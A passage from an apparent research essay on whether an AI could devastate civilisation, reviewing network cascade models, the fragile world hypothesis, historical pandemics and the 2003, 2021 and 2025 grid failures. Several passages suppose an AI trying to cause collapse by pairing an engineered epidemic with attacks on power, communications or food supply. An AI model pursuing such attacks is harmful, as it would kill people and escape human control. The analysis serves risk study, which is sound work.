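Such work is difficult partly because it requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. A baker may be able to feel when dough is ready but struggle to explain it in a recipe, and laboratory work involves many similar judgements. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the need for this knowledge held back even state weapons programmes, which had far more money than Aum. People learn it mainly by working together, so a team that obtains another team's documents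 may still be unable to repeat its results.

This is the best evidence that people need more than a good recipe. That may change as automation and commercial services take over work that once required practical skill. Laboratory trials have begun to test whether AI advice can make up for inexperience. Aum is also only one group, and a better-run one might have got further.

### The discoveries nobody remembers

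Fission, Castle Bravo and mousepox are famous because they were alarming. Experiments that proved as harmless as expected don't appear in books about catastrophe. The famous cases show that small steps sometimes have large consequences, but finding out how often would require counting all the steps that might have gone the same way. Nielsen names asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change as problems that people have handled badly, but he thinks that for each one there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

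The record also leaves out some dangerous cases. If a scientist noticed something terrible and told nobody, the discovery would go unrecorded, and Taylor kept his simplest bomb design to himself.

Even a fair count would leave a lot of doubt about the risk. Suppose that none of n comparable discoveries had led to devastation, and that each had the same independent chance p of doing so. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A clean record of 1,000 discoveries would therefore be good evidence against a risk of more than about 0.3 per cent per discovery. It would still be compatible with no risk at all, or with a risk of 0.2 per cent, which would give the next 1,000 discoveries an 86 per cent chance of including at least one disaster. This uncertainty matters more if discoveries come faster, and Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to uncover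 unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have.

### Is society robust only to dangers it has met?

Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* argues that civilisation feels robust but has only been shown to survive the kinds of trouble it has already had. People rely on "hidden invariants", the essay's term for conditions taken for granted because they have always held. Scientists have found some exceptions to these conditions by luck, and a superintelligent AI could search for the rest deliberately.

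The essay's main example is ritonavir, an HIV drug that Abbott launched in 1996. Two years later a new crystal form appeared, with the same atoms in a different arrangement. It barely dissolved in water, which made the capsules useless, and each new crystal acted as a seed for more. The new form spread through the factory near Chicago, and staff probably carried traces of it to another in Italy. Eventually neither factory could make the original. Replacing the capsules with a different kind took Abbott years and hundreds of millions of dollars. The essay cites an estimate that 15 to 45 per cent of marketed small-molecule drugs may have a more stable form that nobody has found yet.

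Ritonavir shows that a well-understood product can fail in a way nobody foresaw. Abbott had no specific protection against the new crystals, but it had the chemists, money and time to recover, and these resources help with many kinds of unexpected problems. If the estimate is correct, hundreds of drugs share the same hidden weakness, yet very few have failed as ritonavir did. An adversary who searched for such weaknesses might do much more damage than chance has, but would still have to find a way to exploit them.

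Trade and development helped spread a fungus to amphibian populations that had never encountered it. At least 501 species declined, and about 90 of them went extinct. Unlike amphibians, people can close ports and develop treatments, so society can withstand some dangers it has never met. But these responses take time, and they are least likely to help against a new danger that can spread before anyone understands it.

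## Does interdependence make society easy to break?

Society might be fragile because its parts depend on one another, so that an ordinary fault or a well-chosen attack could bring down far more than it hit directly. If so, an AI might be able to cause devastation by finding the right things to break, without inventing a new bomb, virus or mirror organism. That would make the first premise of the argument easier to satisfy.

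### The fragile world hypothesis

David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. The accumulated effects of many technologies could therefore lead to collapse even if none of them were a "black ball" in Bostrom's urn, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

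Manheim's main example is farming. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals. Losing any of these could eventually ruin it, but neighbours could often help, and a problem on one farm seldom affected all of them. A modern farm may rely on satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on distant servers. If the servers go down, the farmer may be unable to run the irrigation or check how much feed is left. Manheim thinks this dependence is growing but probably not yet critical.

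He expects companies to spend too little on resilience. A company that keeps spare stock or a second supplier pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to others who would suffer if it failed. The worst outcome for the company is going out of business, so it has little reason to guard against losses beyond that. In an earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), he described another problem, "complexity overhang". Small failures prompt people to look for weaknesses and pay for repairs. If engineers prevent most small failures, a system can become more complex for years without a thorough review, and the failure that eventually comes is larger.

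The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that it fails if any of them is false. The first is that at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, keeps trading resilience for efficiency. The second is that economic growth does not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap. The third is that fragility stays hard to spot, so some failures come as a surprise.

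Even a fragile system need not collapse. For that, Manheim adds three more conditions:

1. People cannot go back to simpler alternatives, for example because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired.
2. Failures are rare enough that society builds systems far more complex than it can maintain or replace before one fails.
3. Failures set off other failures, or many systems depend on the same weak point.

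Manheim supports these conditions with examples and economic reasoning, but he does not measure how fragile society is or how fast that is changing. Some of his examples suggest robustness instead. He notes that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. Like Bostrom's hypothesis, his sets no date.

The two hypotheses call for partly different remedies. Surveillance and preventive policing would do little against fragility, because a fragile society can collapse without anyone intending it. Restricting technology or strengthening global governance might help with both dangers. Manheim also wants research funders to invest in technologies that make society more resilient. He conceded in 2018 that complexity overhang alone would not cause extinction, because some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-total collapse of food supplies, but he still worried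 that desperate people would fight over what was left.

### How one failure becomes many

The sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when each step follows quickly from the last and there is little slack, so operators can't pause the process or substitute something else while they work out what has gone wrong. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, but a university is not, because a class can usually wait if the lecturer is ill. Perrow argued that serious accidents become almost inevitable when a tightly coupled system is also so complex that small faults combine in ways its operators can't foresee.

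In a cascading failure, one failure causes others, either by cutting off something other systems need or by overloading them. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines, and any line pushed past its limit may fail too. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* that the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles from the first. Engineers therefore can't contain the cascade simply by watching the neighbouring equipment.

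In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once from the same weakness, without any such chain. Suppose a service needs 50 components to work, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If every component has an equally reliable backup that fails independently, the chance that any component and its backup both fail is about 0.5 per cent. If one failure in ten comes from a flaw that the backup shares, that chance rises to about 5 per cent. If every failure comes from a shared flaw, the backups are useless and the chance is again about 40 per cent.

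Shared weaknesses can be hard to see. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but when the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, they discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers bought from it. Manheim also cites the Spectre flaws in computer processors, which affected chips of many designs because the whole industry had adopted the same technique for making them faster.

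Careful engineering can create a further weakness. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued that systems tuned to perform well under expected shocks can be extremely sensitive to unexpected ones. In one of their models, a forest planner puts firebreaks where sparks usually land. The forest can then hold many trees and lose few of them, but a spark in an unusual place may burn a large area. Manheim makes a similar point about backups, since engineers tend to provide just enough for the failures they plan for.

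### A model with a sudden breaking point

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models how failures spread between two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the communications equipment that controls them. The paper uses a 2003 blackout in Italy as an illustration. In the model, each network is a set of nodes joined by random links, and every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node stops working if its partner stops or if it loses its connection to the giant component, the one large cluster that contains a sizeable share of its network's nodes.

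The cascade starts when some nodes in network A fail at random and their partners in network B fail with them. These losses cut other nodes in A off from its giant component, so those nodes and their partners fail too. B's nodes are linked differently from A's, so the losses break B up in different places. The nodes this cuts off in B fail along with their partners in A, and the process continues until a round causes no new failures.

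Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure and k the average number of links per node. Let S be the share of nodes still working at the end in a single network, and M the share in each of two coupled networks. When both networks have the same k, the equations for large random networks reduce to

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

M = p(1 − e^(−kM))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node is connected to the giant component. A coupled node must be connected in both networks, so the second equation squares it.

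A single network keeps a giant component, meaning a connected cluster that contains a large share of its nodes, as long as the fraction of nodes surviving the initial failure is above 1/k, where k is the average number of links per node. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) restated this standard result in a preprint. For the coupled pair, the threshold is 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, the single network holds together until 75 per cent of its nodes have failed, while the coupled networks collapse after the loss of about 39 per cent.

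Solving the two equations for four links per node gives these results:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the initial damage from 38 to 39 per cent barely affects the single network but destroys the coupled pair. Below the threshold, the rounds of failure shrink quickly enough for the cascade to die out. At the threshold, a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes, or about 31 per cent, still work. With slightly more initial damage, the losses continue until both networks fail, because what is left of each is too fragmented to support the other. The second equation then has no solution except M = 0. For a single network, the solution shrinks smoothly to zero as the damage increases.

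A system close to the threshold can therefore look stable even though a little extra damage would destroy it, as Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues explain in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). They add that, in the model, losses near the threshold mount slowly for a long time before they accelerate. Operators who recognised this slow stage might stop the collapse with few resources.

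Coupling also weakens networks that have a few heavily connected hubs. On its own, such a network usually survives random failures because most of them miss the hubs. When two networks are coupled, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other that is easy to cut off. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) found in *Robustness of a Network of Networks* that robustness falls further as more networks depend on one another.

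### Operators, batteries and local power

The model is a poor description of a real power grid. Valdez and colleagues, who include two of the scientists behind the 2010 paper, stress that it does not apply directly to a grid and its control system. In the model, a node outside the giant component stops working, but a real region cut off from the national grid can keep its power if it has enough generators. Engineers sometimes deliberately split a grid into such islands to stop a cascade.

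Korkali and colleagues compared the simple model with more realistic simulations of the 2,383-node Polish grid. They disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random and let the power reroute according to the physics of electrical flow. A communications network let a control centre detect overloaded lines and quickly adjust supply and demand. The more closely they coupled the two networks, the better the grid survived, even when a local loss of power could disable the communications equipment. Coupling did harm only in a third version, in which losing a communications node immediately shut down the generators and cut off the customers attached to it. Korkali and colleagues considered that version unrealistic because engineers try to avoid such designs.

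This is strong evidence against treating every new connection as a new danger, but it doesn't show that grids are safe. In the same simulations, the Polish grid on its own was more fragile than a simple model of spreading failure had suggested. The initial failures were also random, and the operators had full control of the control centre. An intruder who took it over could use the connections that normally stop a cascade to attack the grid.

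Reserves help even in the simple model. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, allowed some nodes to work without a partner, as a control room with its own batteries can. When all of network B depended on A but fewer than about 21 per cent of A's nodes depended on B, the collapse was gradual instead of sudden. But the result depends on the layout. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports that in square grids where a node could depend on a partner at any distance, any amount of coupling made the collapse sudden. In related models with only short-range dependencies, the collapse was gradual.

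The location of failures matters more when somebody chooses the target. According to Valdez and colleagues, some coupled grids withstand scattered failures but collapse completely if all the nodes within a certain radius fail together. That radius doesn't grow with the size of the network, so knocking out a tiny fraction of a very large system could be enough. Of the theoretical results, this is the most worrying if the attacker is intelligent, but it assumes that nobody repairs or isolates the damaged area as the failure spreads.

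### Fragility on a global scale

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to the world as a whole. It covers catastrophes that kill roughly 10 per cent of humanity or more, and divides the risk into four parts. A hazard is the immediate cause of harm, such as a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Vulnerability determines how badly a given hazard hurts society. Amplification makes the total damage much larger than the direct impact, as when air travel turns a local outbreak into a pandemic. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, the danger of very rapid warming would appear only if they stopped.

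Arnscheidt and colleagues see three trends that may be making the world more vulnerable. It is more connected, and the number of air passengers a year rose from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. It is less diverse, with food production relying heavily on a few staple grains, companies and countries. And most people now depend for their survival on technologies that no single person fully understands. These trends have also made society richer and more productive, and the researchers accept that the same trends probably protect it against some small shocks.

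One illustration of the trade-off in interdependence is 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls they all do. Similarly, trade lets a country make up for a local harvest failure with imports, but the loss of several major exporters raises prices everywhere.

Connection sometimes replaces small failures with large ones, but it can also do the reverse. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) describes a model in which a moderate number of links between two networks reduced the largest cascades but made small ones more common. The effect of a new link depends on whether it mainly brings help or spreads failures, and on whether operators can disconnect it in time.

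Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a framework for understanding the risk. They make no forecast, present no new data, and do not estimate how much the three trends have raised the risk. They acknowledge that describing the world as one system can hide the responsibility of particular companies and governments.

The record of rich countries also gives reason to doubt that complex societies are always easier to break. Rich countries depend on more elaborate infrastructure than poor ones, yet they usually lose fewer lives to earthquakes and storms of similar strength, because they can afford sturdier buildings, early warnings and good hospitals. But most of these disasters are local, and undamaged places nearby can send food, engineers and money, so the comparison is much weaker evidence about a failure that strikes everywhere at once.

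### How to tell whether fragility is rising

A long period without disasters can't show whether a society is robust or has a growing complexity overhang, because it would occur in either case. Comparing similar shocks over time would be more informative. If storms of the same strength cut off more services than they did 20 years ago, or repairs take longer, fragility is probably rising. Smaller losses and faster repairs would suggest that it is falling, once researchers had allowed for changes in how many people live in the storms' path.

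In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, cascades get longer as the surviving share p approaches the threshold p_c. The average number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/√(p − p_c), so it doubles when the remaining margin, p − p_c, shrinks to a quarter of its size. If real systems behave similarly, longer chains of failure after similar shocks would be a warning that the margin is shrinking.

Shared dependence is easier to measure directly. In research cited by Manheim, 12 to 13 per cent of the direct suppliers to consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms relied on the same suppliers further up the chain. These figures cover a single point in time, but repeating the survey every few years would show a trend. Governments could also track how many days of medicine hospitals hold, how long backup power lasts and how many staff can still run essential equipment by hand.

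Stocks and skills that exist on paper may not be usable in an emergency, so the best test is to switch off the normal system and see whether people can manage without it. An exercise that staff have rehearsed mostly tests the failures they already expect. Disabling several services together without warning would reveal more, because one service's backup can depend on another service. A hospital's generator, for example, won't run for long if the fuel depot needs mains electricity to pump diesel.

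## What do past pandemics show?

Epidemics have killed large shares of populations faster than all but a few other events, so they are a good test of the argument's fourth premise, that the damage would spread widely and last. The benchmark here is Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation, the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people. A disease can kill far more than 15 per cent of one country's people and still fall well short of that threshold.

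### The Justinianic plague

In 541, plague reached the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern part of the Roman Empire. The first wave lasted until 544, and there were at least 18 more outbreaks by 750. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, historians who think the plague was catastrophic say it killed 15 to 100 million people within a few years, between a quarter and half of the empire's population. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* puts the death toll of the whole pandemic at about 19 per cent of the world's population, which would exceed Bostrom's threshold.

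These figures are hard to reconcile. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites an estimate that the first wave killed 5.6 million people, or 20 per cent of the empire. That implies a population of 28 million, so even if half the empire had died, the toll would have been only 14 million. The estimate also assumes that people in the rest of the empire died at the same rate as those in Constantinople, its crowded capital.

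In *The Justinianic Plague* (2019), Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues challenge the view that the plague was catastrophic. They argue that high estimates of the death toll rest on a few texts, and that papyri, coins, inscriptions and pollen do not support them. They also examined ancient DNA and burials, and found signs of continuity where they would have expected mass death to cause disruption. In a summary for TheScienceBreaker, they say that some cities had major outbreaks while many others did not.

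Coins and inscriptions suggest that mints and stonemasons kept working, but they are weaker evidence that few people died. The empire lost much of its territory in the following century, and some historians blame the plague for shortages of labour, tax revenue and soldiers, but the empire lasted until 1453. If the plague killed half the population, the empire withstood an enormous loss, but if it killed few people, the empire's survival is little evidence that a society can withstand a severe pandemic.

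### The Black Death

The Black Death, a plague pandemic, struck Europe between 1347 and 1352. Many historians estimate that it killed about half of all Europeans, or some 50 million people. That would have been about 12 per cent of the world's population, which was then perhaps 400 million. Deaths in Asia and Africa could have raised the global toll above 15 per cent, but they are much harder to count.

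The European figure may itself be too high, because it relies on a few well-documented places, many of them towns. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, looked for signs of population loss in preserved pollen instead. Growing grain took a lot of labour, so if half the people in a region had died, there should be less cereal pollen in nearby lakes and wetlands and, after some years, more pollen from the shrubs and trees that take over abandoned fields. They compared the century before the Black Death with the century after it, using 1,634 pollen samples from 261 sites. To check the method, they compared pollen with tax payments to the pope in Sweden, where the economy shrank, and in Poland, where it grew.

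After the Black Death, farming fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. It held steady or expanded in Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe. Izdebski and colleagues conclude that the pandemic devastated some regions and had little or no effect on others. They couldn't calculate a death toll from pollen, and they had too few sites to include the Low Countries or central and northern England, where written records are unusually good. Newfield and Izdebski also worked on the reassessment of the Justinianic plague's impact, so the two studies are not fully independent.

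Trade helped determine who caught the plague. After bad harvests in Italy, merchants resumed grain imports from the Black Sea in 1347, and the ships that relieved the shortage also brought the disease. It hardly spread in areas of north-western Italy that did not rely on overseas grain.

Where mortality from the Black Death was high, the population did not recover within a century. In central Italy, fields turned back into woodland. Governments survived better than farms, and England and France soon resumed the Hundred Years' War. Surviving workers eventually earned more because labour had become scarce.

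### The Americas after 1492

The epidemics that followed European contact were much worse. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published regional estimates and calculated that the population of the Americas fell from about 60.5 million in 1492 to six million by about 1600, a loss of 90 per cent. Both figures are uncertain. Other estimates of the original population range from under 10 million to 112 million, and Koch and colleagues included every earlier study without judging its quality.

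The loss was about 10 per cent of the world's population, according to The World, a news outlet. This is below Bostrom's threshold, even though the loss destroyed most of the societies it reached. It also took more than a century, whereas the Black Death crossed Europe in about five years.

One disease did not do all this. Koch and colleagues list at least eight, including smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus, and people who survived one could die of the next. If each of n epidemics kills a share m of the people still alive, and nobody is born in between, the share left at the end is

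(1 − m)^n

Eight successive epidemics that each killed 30 per cent of a population would leave about 6 per cent of it alive. Some single outbreaks killed a larger share. Smallpox killed an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of Mexico's Indigenous people in 1520, and another epidemic killed about 80 per cent in 1545–48.

Conquest made the diseases deadlier. War, slavery and forced relocation weakened people and crowded them together. When too many adults were ill, there were too few healthy people to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest, and famine followed. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that low genetic diversity caused the higher death rates among Indigenous Americans, although some researchers have suggested that it left them less able to resist infection.

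Smallpox had reached the Inca Empire by the late 1520s, before the Spanish conquered it in 1533. The population of central Mexico kept falling until about 1650. Across the Americas, people abandoned about 56 million hectares of farmland, an area roughly the size of France. Indigenous peoples survived, and their descendants number in the tens of millions, but colonial governments replaced the largest Indigenous states.

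### The 1918 influenza and COVID-19

*The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) estimates that the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 40 million people, or 2.1 per cent of the world's population. About two-thirds of them died in 1918. The toll was about a seventh of Bostrom's threshold, but death rates varied widely between countries. India lost 5.2 per cent of its people, the United States 0.5 per cent and Samoa an estimated 22 per cent. Australia kept the disease out during 1918 with a swift quarantine, and its final death rate was 0.3 per cent.

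Barro and colleagues compared economic growth in 42 countries with their deaths from influenza and combat, to separate the effects of influenza from those of the First World War. For each 1 per cent of the population that died of influenza, GDP per person was about 3 per cent lower. They estimated that the pandemic cut GDP per person by about 6 per cent in the typical country, and consumption by about 8 per cent, but could not tell whether these losses were permanent. Historians usually attribute the fall of several empires between 1917 and 1922 to war and revolution rather than influenza.

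If the same relationship held at a death rate of 15 per cent, GDP per person would fall by 45 per cent, and total output would fall further because the population would be smaller. But this estimate is little better than a guess, because none of the 42 countries lost much more than 5 per cent of its people to influenza. It also conflicts with the rise in wages after the Black Death.

In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) found that 14.8 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than expected without a pandemic, with a range of 13.2 to 16.6 million. This was 2.7 times the number of COVID-19 deaths officially reported in those years, but only about 0.19 per cent of the world's population. Reported deaths have since passed 7.1 million, according to *All-Cause Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic in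 a Rural Area*. In Peru, total deaths over the two years were almost double the expected number, but the state did not collapse.

World GDP fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and regained its earlier level in 2021. COVID-19 killed less than a tenth as large a share of humanity as the 1918 influenza did, but the economic loss was about half as large. Governments caused part of that loss deliberately by closing businesses and restricting travel to slow the virus. A fall in output during an epidemic can therefore be a sign that people are acting to contain it.

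### Why most states survived

The shares of world population for the two plagues are rough, since nobody knows how many people were alive at the time.

| Epidemic | Share of world population killed | Speed | Economic effect | Institutions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justinianic plague | Disputed, from 3% or less to 19% | First wave 541–544, more until about 750 | Disputed; less labour and trade, later higher wages | Byzantine Empire survived | Unclear |
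| Black Death | About 12% if half of Europe died, plus deaths elsewhere | About 5 years in Europe | Abandoned farmland in some regions, later higher wages | Most states survived | Over a century where deaths were high |
| Americas after 1492 | About 10% (90% of the Americas) | Over a century | Farming collapsed across large areas | Colonial rule replaced the largest states | Centuries |
| 1918 influenza | 2.1% | About 2 years | GDP per person down 6% in the typical country | Most states survived | Unclear for GDP |
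| COVID-19 | 0.19% in 2020–21 | 2 years | World GDP down about 3% | States survived | About a year for world GDP |

None of these epidemics clearly passed the 15 per cent threshold, although either plague may have done so on the higher estimates. More surprisingly, governments often survived heavy losses. In two smaller cases listed by Koch and colleagues, smallpox killed about 30 per cent of Japan's people in 735 and 20 to 25 per cent of Iceland's in 1707–09, but neither society collapsed.

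One reason is that an epidemic kills people but leaves their fields, tools, roads and buildings intact. Each survivor therefore had more land and equipment, and most knew how to produce their own food. In the mid-fourteenth century, 75 to 95 per cent of the people in every European region lived in the countryside, so a village that lost half its farmers also had half as many people to feed.

### When disease comes with an enemy

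The Americas are the main exception. Unlike Japan and Iceland, they suffered several new diseases in succession while invaders were seizing land and labour. The surviving evidence isn't enough to fully separate the effects of disease and invasion. Eight epidemics that each killed 30 per cent of the remaining population could account for the whole loss, but war, hunger and enslavement were partly responsible for those death rates.

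An active enemy can make the same disease do more damage. Quarantine fails if soldiers force people to move, and the sick die of thirst or hunger if nobody is free to look after them. An enemy can also prevent recovery by holding the land and stores that survivors need. An AI trying to cause a collapse might combine an epidemic with attacks on communications, power or food distribution, and the long history of states surviving plague would then be much less reassuring.

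The comparison with European colonists is limited because they had soldiers, settlers and local allies present for generations. An AI would need robots, human helpers or lasting control of important machines to keep up similar pressure. It could not catch the disease, but it would depend on power stations and data centres that sick people could not maintain. On the other hand, colonists had a reason to keep people alive because they wanted workers to exploit, while an attacker trying to kill everyone would have no such reason.

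An epidemic does not always cause a collapse, even when a society is at war. The plague of Athens in 430 BCE killed about a quarter of the city's people during its war with Sparta, but Athens fought on for about 25 more years before it lost.

### What has changed since then

Modern societies may cope worse than earlier ones with the same death rate because their supply systems depend on specialists. A village can divide a dead farmer's work among neighbours, but few people can run a power station. Suppose a plant has 12 trained operators and needs at least eight. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being absent, the chance of having too few is about 0.4 per cent. If each has a 40 per cent chance of being absent, the chance of having too few rises to about 56 per cent. Most of the absent operators may be alive but ill, caring for relatives or afraid to come in.

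The Black Death took about five years to cross Europe. Aircraft can now carry an infection between continents within a day, before the first patients feel ill. A modern epidemic could therefore strike most countries at nearly the same time, leaving few unaffected ones to send doctors or food to the rest.

Engineered pathogens might be worse than natural ones. Evolution favours pathogens that keep spreading, and this may or may not make them deadly. A pathogen that kills its host too soon loses chances to infect others, although this limit is weak for plague, which lives mainly in rodents and their fleas. A designer could aim for harm directly and might release several pathogens together, so that people who escaped one still faced others. But such pathogens are difficult to design, and they would keep evolving after release, perhaps into milder forms.

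Antibiotics, which medieval doctors lacked, now make plague treatable. Clean water, better food and knowledge of what causes a disease also help. Barro and colleagues found that countries with higher incomes before the 1918 influenza tended to have lower death rates (a correlation of −0.43), which they attribute partly to better health services and organisation. Governments can now track outbreaks with laboratory tests, and fast detection and vaccines may matter even more.

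Remote work lets many people keep working while avoiding infection. Farm workers, nurses and water plant operators have to work in person, but they can meet fewer infected people when others work from home. A rich country can also pay people to stay at home for months. These advantages are large against a disease like influenza, but they would be smaller if a much deadlier disease kept essential workers away from work or disabled hospitals and laboratories.

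### How often do extreme epidemics occur?

Five famous cases can't show how common such disasters are. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, including death tolls and durations for 182 of them. They measured the intensity of each epidemic as

i = s / (d × S)

An epidemic's intensity is its average number of deaths per year divided by the world's population when it began. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

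The chance that a severe epidemic exceeds intensity i is proportional to i^(−0.71). This is a "fat tail", meaning that extreme events become rare only slowly as intensity rises. An epidemic ten times as intense as another is only about five times as rare, whereas human height has a thin tail, and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

The number of new epidemics varies widely over time, so Marani and colleagues used the rate from 2000 to 2019 to estimate present risk. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once in 880 years, a correction of the 400 years they first published. For an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19, the corrected estimate is once in 129 years, which implies about a 54 per cent chance of at least one in a century. They suggest that COVID-19 might have been eight times as intense without lockdowns and other controls. An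 epidemic of that intensity would be expected once in 523 years, which implies about a 17 per cent chance in a century, or 44 per cent if new diseases start to emerge three times as often.

If the same curve held for much worse epidemics, one that killed 15 per cent of humanity in a year would occur about once in 9,000 years, or have roughly a 1 per cent chance of occurring per century. But such an epidemic would be 26 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, and the data offer little support for extending the curve that far. The record begins after the Black Death, and many of its death tolls are uncertain. Marani and colleagues also left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and treatments had begun to change the outcome, so their curve describes epidemics from before modern medicine could do much to stop them.

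### Why nature sets no limit on deliberate epidemics

Even a perfect record of natural epidemics would give only part of the risk. Let n be the yearly chance of a natural epidemic that devastates civilisation and d the yearly chance of a deliberate one. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − n)(1 − d)

The historical record helps to estimate n, the natural risk, but is almost no help in estimating d, the deliberate risk. Four centuries of natural epidemics would look the same even if d had been zero until last year. d depends on how many people or AI systems could make such a pathogen, how many would want to, and how well others could stop them. If n is one in 9,000 and d is one in 1,000 (a figure made up for illustration), deliberate pandemics account for about nine-tenths of the risk.

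The absence of catastrophic biological attacks so far is only slightly more useful as evidence of future risk. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons shows how hard such attacks were for one determined group in the 1990s. If AI assistance made them much easier, that failure would be a poor guide to future attempts.

Past epidemics show that a disease can do at least as much harm as the worst of them did. One outbreak in sixteenth-century Mexico may have killed 80 per cent of the people in the areas it reached, though they were already suffering under conquest. Milder outbreaks, however many there have been, cannot show that a deliberately made disease would kill a smaller share.

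## What do infrastructure failures show?

Unlike a pandemic, which kills people directly, an infrastructure failure cuts them off from services they depend on. The largest failures since 2000 show how easily modern systems break and, more importantly for the argument about collapse, how long they stay broken.

### Two blackouts and a near miss

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) dates the first computer failures at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, to 14:14. The operators lost their alarms and didn't realise it. Between 15:05 and 15:57 three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. Another major line shut down at 16:05:57, and less than five minutes later the north-east had split from the rest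 of the eastern grid.

Some American customers waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion and concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Operators had nearly two hours to act but did not know anything was wrong. Congress made reliability rules enforceable two years later.

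The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 left no such time. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

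The cause was runaway voltage. Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. When voltage in southern Spain rose too high, some generators disconnected to protect themselves. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers, which is the standard remedy when there is too little electricity. This could not stop the collapse, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

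ENTSO-E found no single root cause of the blackout. Spain allowed voltages close to the level at which generators disconnect. Many renewable plants could not adjust to changes in voltage, some conventional plants gave less help controlling it than the rules required, and operators had to switch on other voltage-control equipment by hand. Operators had also just damped an oscillation in the grid, which had raised the voltage. The blackout revived a dispute over Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the government and some experts rejected the claim that renewables were to blame. Unlike the theoretical cascades in simple network models, this one largely stopped at the French border. It affected a small area of France, but the rest of Europe felt no significant disturbance.

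Texas came close to a complete blackout in February 2021. A grid must generate as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. If it generates too little, the frequency of its alternating current falls below the normal 60 hertz. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), describes how power stations failed in extreme cold faster than operators could reduce demand. At 1:51 a.m. on 15 February the frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed below that level for nine minutes, protective equipment would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running, and the whole Texas grid might have gone down.

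Operators cut off more customers, and the frequency recovered after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. NBC DFW reported that, according to the grid operator, ERCOT, Texas had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a blackout that could have lasted months. A total blackout was less certain than that countdown suggests. The frequency fell as low as 59.304 hertz, and at 59.3 hertz equipment would have begun disconnecting customers automatically. Those disconnections might have saved the grid, but nobody can be sure, because the low and rapidly changing frequency also knocked out 13 generating units.

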